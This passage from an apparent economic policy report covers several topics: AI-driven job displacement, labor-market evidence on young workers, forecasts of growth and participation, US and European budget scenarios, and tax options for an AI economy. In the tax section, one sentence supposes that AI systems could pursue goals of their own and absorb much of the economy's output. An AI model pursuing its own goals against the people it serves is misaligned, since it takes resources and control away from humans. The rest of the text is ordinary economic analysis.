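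### When legislatures override triggers

A future Congress can suspend or repeal a trigger. The House bill would also let the Treasury suspend or change the AI tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and mass unemployment might well count as one.

Critics can also point out that Congress still had to act despite the existing trigger. It has passed temporary benefit extensions in every recession of the past 40 years. The Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration concluded in *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (2021) that Extended Benefits needed ad hoc adjustments to work well in the Great Recession.

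Congress has timed extensions of unemployment benefits rather well without a formula. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared its extensions between 2001 and 2015 with 18 automatic designs. For the same cost, Congress paid benefits at times when jobs were scarcer on average. A legislature can consider things no one thought to put in a formula, which would be especially valuable with a technology as unfamiliar as AI.

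But Congress did not reliably renew emergency unemployment benefits. They lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014, the maximum number of extra weeks fell from 67 to zero at once. People who needed the money for rent could not know whether Congress would renew it.

The same study found that automatic extensions would have cost about as much as Congress eventually spent. They look expensive because the Congressional Budget Office compares a bill with current law, which doesn't include the emergency extensions that Congress will probably pass. Legislators therefore see a large cost now for a program that may do nothing for years.

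A trigger's main political advantage is that aid can start without a new vote, even when legislators can't agree. Opponents then have to win a vote to stop it, after voters have started to count on the money.

This advantage is weaker when a trigger takes money away. Since 1975, Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices, and Congress has delayed an increase only once, by six months in 1983. In 1997, Congress passed a formula that limited what Medicare paid doctors, but it blocked the required cuts every year from 2003 until it repealed the formula in 2015.

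Staged plans for AI contain both kinds of trigger. Longer unemployment benefits would probably survive, since many voters would receive them. If an AI tax rose with unemployment, a few wealthy companies would have a strong reason to fight each increase, and they could argue that higher taxes during a slump would eliminate more jobs. Ending a first-tier measure, as Anthropic plans to do at some point, would be difficult for the same reason. A legislature that wants the whole sequence to work would do better to collect some of the tax from the start, as the House bill does, and to create each subsidy with an end date.

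## What forecasts and labor market data say about size and speed

Supporters of these policies disagree about how much AI will disrupt the economy and how soon. Most economists expect roughly the mild scenario by 2030 but see a small chance of far larger changes. Labor market evidence is still limited. US employers have hired fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, but researchers have found no widespread job losses.

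### What economists and AI specialists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the survey introduced earlier, which asked economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public about three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. Participants spent about eight hours on it, and the experts earned $100 an hour, so the answers should be more considered than those in an ordinary poll. But only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed it.

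In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical work. These abilities count only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate scenario 47 percent and the rapid scenario 14 percent.

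Participants first forecast the economy without assuming any scenario, then under each scenario. The table shows each group's median forecast for GDP growth, averaged over five years, and for labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. That share was about 62 percent in early 2026.

| Group | Growth to 2030, rapid AI | Growth to 2050, no scenario assumed | Growth to 2050, rapid AI | Participation in 2050, no scenario assumed | Participation in 2050, rapid AI |
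|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Skilled forecasters | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Without assuming any particular scenario, all four groups expect growth of about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030. They differ more about where rapid AI progress would lead by 2050. In that scenario, the AI specialists expect annual growth of 5.3 percent, which would double the economy in 13 years, and the economists expect 3.5 percent, which would double it in 20. Even the economists' figure would resemble growth during the boom after the Second World War. The economists also expect rapid progress to be accompanied by a fall in labor force participation to a level last seen before most women had paid jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half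 of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mainly to an aging population.

These forecasts are mild compared with the scenarios in the 2026 model. Over the same five years, growth in the model averages about 2.3 percent in the modest case, 3.7 percent in the substantial case and 7.9 percent in the extreme case. Even economists who assume that AI will outperform people at most work expect slightly less growth by 2030 than in the substantial case, where AI does only 12 percent of human work. The reason they gave most often was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, lower immigration and shortages of chips and energy.

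The median forecasts leave out a small chance of a much worse outcome for workers. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress and found about a 14 percent chance that the labor force participation rate would be below 45 percent. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labor force. Since rapid progress itself was also given a 14 percent chance, the overall chance is about 2 percent, plus any chance of the same outcome under slower progress.

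Experts' disagreement about 2050 was mostly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive. Two economists could therefore agree on what an AI system can do and still expect very different growth. The economists' policy preferences fit their fairly mild forecasts, with 72 percent supporting retraining, 37 percent a universal basic income and 14 percent a job guarantee.

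### What the public's answers imply

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it for the tasks it could do, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They did not ask about GDP or unemployment. They then entered each person's answers into their model.

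The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030 but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. About half of that use would replace workers, who would need about eight months to find a new job, compared with three in normal times. In the model, the median result is very close to the substantial case, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, unemployment of 4.6 percent and 4.2 percent fewer cognitive jobs.

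These medians come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, or 30 percent of the sample. They exclude anyone who chose "not sure" on any question, so they underrepresent people who are uncertain. The model also needs several inputs that the survey didn't cover, such as how many new tasks AI creates and how fast wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues kept those at their values for the substantial case, which pulls the results toward it.

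Opinions also vary widely. About three in ten respondents think AI won't speed up even the tasks that suit it, while nearly half think it will make them at least twice as fast. The middle half of the results ranges from GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent, so there is considerable support for both milder and more dramatic outcomes than the median.

People forecast lower growth when asked directly than their beliefs about AI imply. The public group in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast growth of 2.4 percent a year up to 2030, whereas the answers to Anthropic's survey imply about 3.7 percent. The samples and dates differ, which may explain some of the gap. People may also not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model may overestimate how much extra output capable AI would produce.

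### Disagreement about timing

Karger and colleagues had collected all their responses by February 2026, and some people now expect advanced AI sooner than they did then. Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He expects AI that does AI research to make many years' worth of progress in a single year.

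Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this will happen so quickly. In a November discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave such a burst of progress a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He is not convinced that AI could keep making research much more efficient while computing power and real-world data stayed roughly fixed.

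Erdil is the more cautious forecaster in this argument, but even his dates would matter a great deal for policy. His median date for full automation is 2040, four years before a child born in 2026 turns 18, so a capital account opened at that child's birth might mature in an economy that needs little human labor. His odds for the next three years are also close to the 14 percent that economists gave to rapid progress, although the two definitions differ.

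In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls the idea that existing models can already take over office work "totally wrong", because they lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. So he, too, would expect little job loss in 2026, and a calm labor market is weak evidence against his forecast.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI affects jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for millions of US workers at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The paper compares workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

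Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell 19 percent relative to the others, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

The economists' summary of their latest revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds several details:

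- Employers mainly hired fewer young people. They did not let many more of them go.
- The declines occurred mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Where AI mainly assists, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers.
- Young workers lost jobs in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on skills learned through practice.
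- Base pay has changed much less than employment.

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google pointed to higher interest rates, while others suspected remote work or earlier overhiring by technology companies. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management says employers are neither hiring nor firing many people, which makes it hard to find a first job.

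Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or control for remote work, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it opened before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's total hiring, the results point in the same direction but depend more on the method. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

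Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data, using employer records through 2025 and, through September 2026, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They measured how far young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind other young workers, and compared that gap with the same gap among older workers. The difference between the two gaps was about 16 percent in the employer records and 12 percent in the household survey.

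However, the household result depends on how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, it dropped to 2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In the same comparison for the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermaths, long before generative AI, young workers in the same industries fell behind by about 15 and 18 percent. So a gap of this size can have other causes, and young people seem to lose ground in these jobs when hiring weakens. But the United States had no recession this time. Exposed industries also cut older workers in the earlier episodes, whereas recently their employment of older workers has held steady or grown. AI and a general hiring slump that hurts newcomers most both remain plausible causes.

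A 19 percent gap can easily go unnoticed in national totals. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 are 8 of every 100 workers, and 3 of those 8 have exposed jobs. An 11 percent fall in those jobs would remove about 1 job in 300 across the economy. Unemployment would rise by less than that, because some of those young people would find other work or stay in school.

### Studies that measure the use of AI

The payroll study relies on estimates of what AI could do in each occupation. In the Anthropic report *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined such estimates with records of how people use Claude at work. They found no effect on unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. Young people started jobs in those occupations about 14 percent less often, but Massenkoff and McCrory describe this decline as barely statistically significant. Some of the young people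 may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen different careers.

The study's unemployment result is less reassuring than it appears, because comparing unemployment by former occupation misses graduates who have never had a job. The study also isn't independent of the 2026 model, since McCrory worked on both and the model's starting estimate of affected tasks comes from the study.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides a more direct test by linking large Danish surveys of AI adoption to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet the study found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces, and could rule out any average effect above 2 percent.

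Work had changed in other ways, with employers adding tasks such as checking what AI produces and fitting it into existing systems. Some users moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers had appeared everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Karger and colleagues recount that an earlier version of the study found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark similar to the American one, but the decline was not linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. If AI were replacing junior staff directly, the firms that used it should have cut back more. AI could still have contributed if firms stopped hiring because they expected to adopt it later, or because their clients now use it. But the Danish result is the best reason so far to doubt that AI explains most of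 the gap.

Evidence from individual firms elsewhere is mixed. Meng and Chen cite one American study that found firms that adopted AI hired junior staff more slowly, and another that found firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

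The Danish results cover only the first two years after ChatGPT, when most people used AI as a chatbot. They provide good evidence that widespread chatbot use need not cut pay or hours, but much weaker evidence about the effects of agents that can complete an entire assignment.

### More code, but fewer extra products

Software development shows how a large increase in one kind of work can produce a much smaller increase in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to use AI to double their output. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The result is impressive, but developers can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller changes.

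According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

Both figures could be right. Suppose a release takes 100 days of work, 36 of them spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI makes people 2.8 times as fast at writing code, the 36 days shrink to 13. The release now takes 77 days, so the team can complete 30 percent more releases in a year. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could complete only 56 percent more.

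This is a small example of the weak-link argument, and it supports economists who expect fast AI to bring only moderate growth. But the limit could move if AI also became good at reviewing, testing and planning. If AI cut all 100 days of work to 10, the team could complete ten times as many releases. Demand would then become the limit, and the download figures suggest that people may not want that much more software.

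The finding also doesn't show how jobs will be affected. A company that can release 30 percent more software might sell more and keep all its developers, or it might release the same amount with fewer people if customers don't want more. Sales and staffing at software companies are therefore more useful evidence for planning than the amount of code they write.

### Why calm data fit both cases

Neither unemployment nor productivity growth shows a clear effect of AI so far. The labor share is at a record low, but it had already been declining for decades.

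Korinek and colleagues offer two interpretations. The economy may be in the modest case, with effects that stay small, or it may be at the very beginning of something more extreme. Their model can't tell these apart yet, because its three cases separate almost entirely after 2027. Their formula for the spread of AI gives these shares of human work done with AI:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
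|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| January 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

In January 2027, the share of work done with AI differs by only one percentage point between the modest and extreme cases, which is too small a gap for existing surveys to measure. According to the Census Bureau, the firms that used AI in late 2025 employed 32 percent of workers, and in 23 percent of firms, workers used generative AI for their own tasks. Neither figure measures how much work people did with AI, because a law firm that uses it for one letter a month counts the same as one that uses it for every contract.

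Evidence that fits every scenario equally well shouldn't change anyone's odds. A planner who gave the extreme case a 10 percent chance at the start of 2026 should still put it near 10 percent after a year of low unemployment. The same reasoning applies to alarming evidence such as the gap for young workers, which would be unsurprising both in the modest case, where AI affects a few kinds of entry-level work, and in the early stages of the extreme one.

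Labor market data have been stable, so people who predicted large job losses by 2026 were wrong about the speed. They could still be right that AI will eventually displace many workers, but their error should reduce confidence in the dates they give now.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

| Measure | Fits a lasting mild case | Fits the start of a major one |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Narrows when hiring recovers | Keeps widening and spreads to older workers |
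| How employers shrink exposed occupations | They leave some positions unfilled | They lay off many more people than in other occupations |
| Share of human work done with AI, January 2028 | About 2 percent | 7 percent or more |
| Pay in exposed occupations | Keeps pace with other pay | Falls behind, especially for new hires |
| Firms that use AI heavily | Hire about as much as similar firms | Cut staff while output rises |

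The age pattern may give the earliest warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. If a general slump in hiring caused the gap between younger and older workers, it should narrow once employers hire more freely. If AI caused it and continues to improve, workers in their thirties and forties should start to fall behind too. A gap that stayed the same size would be hard to interpret, because AI could have permanently removed some entry-level work without threatening anyone else.

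Layoffs will probably come later than weak hiring. In the 2026 model, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal month, or more than 7 percent a year. Employers could reduce their cognitive workforce at that rate without laying anyone off, though fewer people quit when jobs are scarce. The substantial case requires a reduction of only 3.9 percent over three and a half years, so it could happen with hardly any extra layoffs. A surge of layoffs in exposed occupations, without a similar surge elsewhere, would suggest faster disruption. If layoffs rose everywhere, a recession would be the more likely cause.

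Employment in cognitive occupations is a slower indicator. Applying the earlier 2030 calculation to January 2028 gives a fall since mid-2026 of roughly 0.1 percent in the modest case, 1 percent in the substantial case and 3 to 4 percent in the extreme case. The extreme case would mean a loss of more than three million jobs, which official surveys would certainly detect, but the difference between the modest and substantial cases would be easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation. Data from 2027 and early 2028 could therefore be strong evidence against the extreme case, but governments may have to wait until 2029 to tell the other two apart.

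Researchers could learn more from the same two years with better data. Meng and Chen call for records of how individual employers recruit, replace departing staff and end jobs. If researchers also knew which of those employers used AI and when they started, they could check whether hiring fell afterward. The Danish study shows this is possible in a country that can link surveys to administrative records.

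In the model, AI improves and spreads smoothly. If Patel is right about a burst of progress, 2027 could look like the modest case and 2029 like the extreme one. His forecast will be easier to test by the end of 2028, when he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Cheap robots with that ability would threaten the physical jobs that displaced office workers move into in the 2026 model.

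## Whether public budgets can pay for the major case

Faster growth would give governments more money to support people whom AI displaces. But in the major case income also shifts from workers to owners of capital, and many governments tax capital more lightly than wages. A country could therefore become much richer while its government struggled to pay for basic incomes, longer benefits or public jobs.

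### Four scenarios for the US budget

Dynan and colleagues start from a Congressional Budget Office projection in which US federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then add four possible effects of AI, and assume that Congress leaves tax and spending laws as they are:

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | GDP after 30 years, against the baseline | Jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, against the baseline |
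|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad gains | 0.5 point | +16% | No losses | Everyone, in proportion to income | −39% of GDP |
| 2. More inequality | 0.5 point | +16% | No losses | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth | −49% of GDP |
| 3. Lost jobs and new jobs | 0.5 point | +16% | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 point | Same as in 2 | −49% of GDP |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | +35% | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Capital owners in the top fifth | −49% of GDP |

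Even with these reductions, debt would end well above today's level. In the Harvard Griffin GSAS interview *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, Dynan says it would end at about 135 percent of GDP in the first scenario and 125 percent in the others.

The second scenario is better for the budget than the first because federal taxes are progressive. Households in the top fifth pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes on average, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The third scenario has the same result as the second because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers make up for the lost labor. They leave out the cost of extra benefits for people who lose their jobs, so the third and fourth results are probably too favorable.

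The fourth scenario has twice the productivity gain of the second but reduces debt no further, because the government collects only about 15 percent of the extra income. Dynan and colleagues derive this rate from two others. New investments that earn just enough to attract funding face a rate of about 10 percent, while income from existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28 percent in corporate and capital gains taxes combined. They assume an equal mix, which gives 19 percent, and lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

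A simplified calculation shows why the rate matters. Suppose the economy without AI produces 100 and the government collects 20.6. The second scenario adds 16, of which the government collects 4.1, so revenue rises to 21.3 percent of the larger economy. The fourth adds 35, but the government collects only 5.3 of it, so revenue falls to 19.1 percent. Government spending also falls further as a share of the economy in the fourth scenario, which roughly offsets the lower revenue share.

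If workers in the top fifth shared the gains, the 25.9 percent rate would apply to all the extra income. Debt would then be about 81 percent of GDP, which is below the baseline by 94 percent of GDP and lower than today. Congress could get a similar result by taxing the extra capital income at 25.9 percent, as long as investment did not fall. The assumed mix of profits also matters, because existing taxes would collect more than 15 percent if AI mainly produced unusually high profits for a few dominant companies.

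### Why much of the improvement may be illusory

Spending that grows more slowly than the economy accounts for 30 points of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario. Existing debt also shrinks relative to GDP, which adds 7 points after subtracting higher interest costs. Higher revenue relative to GDP adds only 2 points.

Spending lags for several reasons. Social Security raises current retirees' benefits in line with prices, so those benefits don't grow with productivity. As incomes rise, fewer families qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The spending that Congress sets each year, including defense and research, falls from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP.

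Congress would have to accept all this for 30 years, and its record suggests it wouldn't. Defense spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for three decades, and other annually approved spending and total revenue have shown none for six decades. If Congress raised spending enough to cancel the whole 30 points, debt would end up at about 166 percent of GDP. That assumption is extreme, since Congress might well leave the Social Security formula alone, but the result shows how little of the improvement comes from tax revenue.

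In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), Bastani, Graetz and colleagues find the same weakness in European budgets. They model countries where taxes pay for health care and education. When AI raises wages across the economy, nurses and teachers cost more too, and richer citizens want more health care and education. In the main scenario, machines take over an additional 5 percent of tasks in private industry and 2.5 percent in public services.

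In the model, if EU governments provide all the services people want, their deficits rise by nearly 1 percent of output, even though the economy grows by 12 percent. If they freeze services at today's level, deficits fall by 1.5 percent of output. Services can grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, but people want them to grow by 11.3 percent. The model has no unemployment, so these figures leave out the cost of supporting displaced workers.

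Estimates for the next decade are also discouraging. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, calculate that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the annual federal deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP. But effects specific to AI could cancel more than half of that gain. Medical advances would let people live longer and collect pensions for longer, displaced workers would need support, income would shift to capital, interest rates would rise, and an AI arms race might increase defense spending.

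An opinion piece in Reason (2026) estimates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would bring in $834 billion in 2036, only about a fifth of that year's deficit. It starts from a deficit of about 9.5 percent of GDP, much larger than the one Harris and colleagues start from.

Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a more favorable scenario from the Budget Lab at Yale, in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year and the deficit shrinks. But the scenario assumes full employment, which the major case would not have. The Budget Lab, too, warns about lightly taxed capital and higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026).

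### What the support would cost

A UBI of $15,000 a year would cost the United States more than $5 trillion, or about a sixth of its annual output. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. Yet $15,000 is slightly below the poverty line for a person living alone.

Replacing existing benefits would pay for part of a UBI, but many recipients would get less. The average Social Security retirement benefit is more than $22,500, so a typical retiree who received a UBI instead would be at least $7,500 a year worse off. Research that Dynan and colleagues cite finds that a UBI would direct more money to middle-income people and to working-age adults without children or disabilities.

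The $5 trillion figure overstates the net burden, because someone who receives $15,000 and pays $15,000 more in tax is no worse off. But the government would still have to collect the money, and high tax rates can discourage work and investment even when people get the money back.

Compensating only the workers who lose income would cost less. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' total income at what it would have been without AI would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined.

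The same calculation is possible for their other cases. Without AI, cognitive workers would receive about 37 percent of GDP, which is 62.4 percent of the 60 percent that goes to labor. The table multiplies that share by the fall in their total pay, and compares the result with what the government would collect from the additional capital income at Dynan and colleagues' 15 percent rate. Except in the last column, all figures are percentages of what GDP would have been without AI:

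| Case in 2030 | Increase in GDP | Pay that cognitive workers lose | Revenue from extra capital income at 15 percent | Lost pay as a share of the GDP increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7% |
| Substantial | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 21% |
| Extreme | 32.4 | 11.6 | 4.9 | 36% |
| "So-so" AI with scarce capital | 7.2 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 84% |

Existing taxes would cover all of the loss in the modest case, about two thirds of it in the substantial case and about two fifths in the extreme case. Covering the full loss in the extreme case would require a tax of about 36 percent on the extra capital income. That is close to the 37 percent top federal income tax rate on wages, so the sum is large but not absurd. The actual rate would have to be higher, because companies need some of that income to replace worn-out equipment.

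In the variant in the last row, AI replaces many workers but saves little, and compensation would take 84 percent of the economy's gains.

### Which taxes to use, and when

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) matches taxes to two stages of AI development. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people own the machines and spend the proceeds. In the second, AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing part of it, so much of the economy's output never reaches human consumers. This could happen if AI systems pursued goals of their own, or if a few extremely rich owners reinvested nearly everything.

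Taxes on wages lose their power as the labor share falls. The most revenue they can raise, as a share of output, is:

labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

Here ε measures how much less people work when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, taxes on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when labor receives 60 percent of income, 37 percent when it receives 45 percent, and under 10 percent when it receives 10 percent. All US taxes now raise about 25 percent of GDP. So even in the extreme case for 2030, taxes on wages could in theory still pay for government. They would fall short only if paid work nearly disappeared.

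**Consumption taxes** are Korinek and Lockwood's main choice for the first stage. They apply to all spending, whatever the source of the money, including wealth built up before the tax began. A constant rate also leaves the return on saving unchanged. With a 25 percent tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 today. If it is invested at 10 percent instead, it buys goods worth $88 next year, or 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on investment income would cut that return to 5 percent.

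Anthropic noted in its October 2025 list that 37 of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have a value-added tax, and the United States is the exception. Replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Poor households spend most of their income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of it, and Korinek and Lockwood would return revenue through equal payments to everyone. A very high rate would encourage evasion, and the tax would collect little from the rich while they were saving. If an owner spent only a tenth of an AI windfall, a 25 percent tax would collect 2 percent of the windfall that year.

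Token taxes work as consumption taxes if they apply only to people who use AI for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses because taxing a useful input makes production less efficient. Taxes meant to slow automation, by contrast, target business use. Exempting businesses would remove much of the revenue, since a company that replaced its call center with AI would owe nothing.

Several American politicians and executives want broader versions. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, proposed by Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, and a 3 percent levy on AI revenue, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A 3 percent levy on about $23 billion of AI revenue could raise $700 million, the starting budget of the proposed Automation Adjustment Assistance. Paying for the $15,000 UBI with the same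 levy would require $170 trillion of AI revenue, more than five times the annual output of the United States.

A fixed charge per token also becomes a heavier tax as prices fall. If it starts at 1 percent of the price and the price falls by 99 percent, as it has for some models, the charge equals the entire new price. The defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that a US token tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive. *Position* (2026), which argues for token taxes, proposes a three-stage audit to enforce them, but auditors would struggle to check a model that a company runs on its own machines.

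**Taxes on computing hardware** belong mainly in the second stage. If introduced earlier, they would discourage companies from building data centers. That could hurt workers as well as owners, because in the model of Korinek and colleagues, scarce capital lowers the average wage.

In the second stage, a consumption tax would not reach most of the economy, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows by 20 percent a year before tax. A 12 percent tax on the grown stock raises 14.4 in the first year but slows growth to about 6 percent a year. A 4 percent tax raises only 4.8 in the first year but leaves growth at about 15 percent, and after 13 years its annual revenue is higher.

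In their simplest model, the recommended tax rate is about 4 percent a year, which reflects how much people prefer consumption now to later. Changing one assumption about those preferences raises the rate to about 11 percent. The model also assumes that an AI entity owns all the capital in the economy, so neither figure is suitable for setting a tax today.

**Higher taxes on capital income** could supplement consumption taxes in the first stage, once those reach their practical limit. They would be the quickest option to introduce. Dynan and colleagues cite the law professor Zachary Liscow, who would return the top income tax rate to its pre-2017 level, raise the corporate rate and end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. These changes would not require a new kind of tax or a way to value private companies.

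The main drawback of taxing profits is lost investment. In theory, a government could avoid this by taxing only profits above the level needed to attract investors, such as a monopoly's, but these are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and the tenth returns $110 million, a 10 percent gain overall. A 50 percent tax on the winner's profit, with no deduction for the nine losses, would turn that gain into a 40 percent loss.

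The effect of a capital tax on inequality also depends on how the government spends the revenue. Growiec and colleagues find that in the short run the tax reduces inequality less if it pays for wage subsidies than if it pays for a UBI, and increases inequality if the revenue subsidizes AI.

**A tax on business wealth** would raise money from companies that become valuable long before they report a profit. The tax scholar David Gamage proposes a low rate alongside ordinary income tax, because companies can manipulate reported profits or dispute valuations but would find it harder to do both. At a rate of 0.5 percent, a company worth $500 billion would owe $2.5 billion even in a year with no profit. It might not have the cash, and its value could collapse soon after it paid. Letting companies pay in shares would solve the cash problem, but the public would then own the shares and bear the loss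 if their value collapsed.

A tax aimed only at AI companies requires a definition of an AI company. Dynan and colleagues call this a daunting challenge, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reports similar doubts about earlier proposals to tax robots. A bank might train its own model to approve loans, and a search engine might use AI to sell more advertising. Neither sells AI, but both profit from it, and an official would have to decide how much of their profit came from AI. A company that does sell AI could move that business into a subsidiary and report its profits elsewhere. Broad taxes on consumption, profits or capital gains avoid these disputes, which is a good reason to prefer them even when the income comes from AI.

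### Countries that buy AI from abroad

Most countries will buy AI services from foreign companies, which could strain their budgets more than buying from domestic ones. Suppose a European firm pays call-center staff €10 million a year, of which the government collects €4 million in income tax and social contributions. The firm replaces them with a foreign AI service for €6 million, and its profit rises by €4 million. At a 25 percent corporate tax rate, the government collects €1 million on the added profit in place of the €4 million. It may also have to pay benefits to the former staff. A domestic AI supplier would pay some tax on its profits, and its employees would pay tax on their wages.

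Bastani and colleagues find the same effect in their model of the whole economy. If foreigners supply the additional capital, European deficits rise even when governments freeze public services. Foreign owners spend their income abroad, so it escapes consumption tax, and it also escapes capital tax where countries tax investors by residence. If the capital is domestically owned and governments meet the demand for services, deficits rise more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because countries differ in how much more heavily they tax labor than capital.

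Raising the tax on capital located in the country would not solve this, because the data centers and the companies' headquarters may be abroad. A value-added tax works better, since it applies where the customer lives. It would cover AI subscriptions that consumers buy from abroad and the final products of local firms that use AI.

Gamage would apply the same principle to profits. Governments would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and divide its worldwide profit according to where its customers are. If an AI company made $10 billion in profit and 5 percent of its sales were in Portugal, Portugal could tax $500 million of that profit, wherever the company had its headquarters. This would be politically difficult because the company's home country would lose revenue. The United States has already threatened tariffs against countries that tax the sales of its technology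 companies, and a small country that depends on American AI would have little power to resist such threats.

These countries could also buy shares in foreign AI companies through a public fund, but many would have to borrow to do so. The poorest countries have the least to invest and often the weakest tax administrations.

### When costs arrive before revenue

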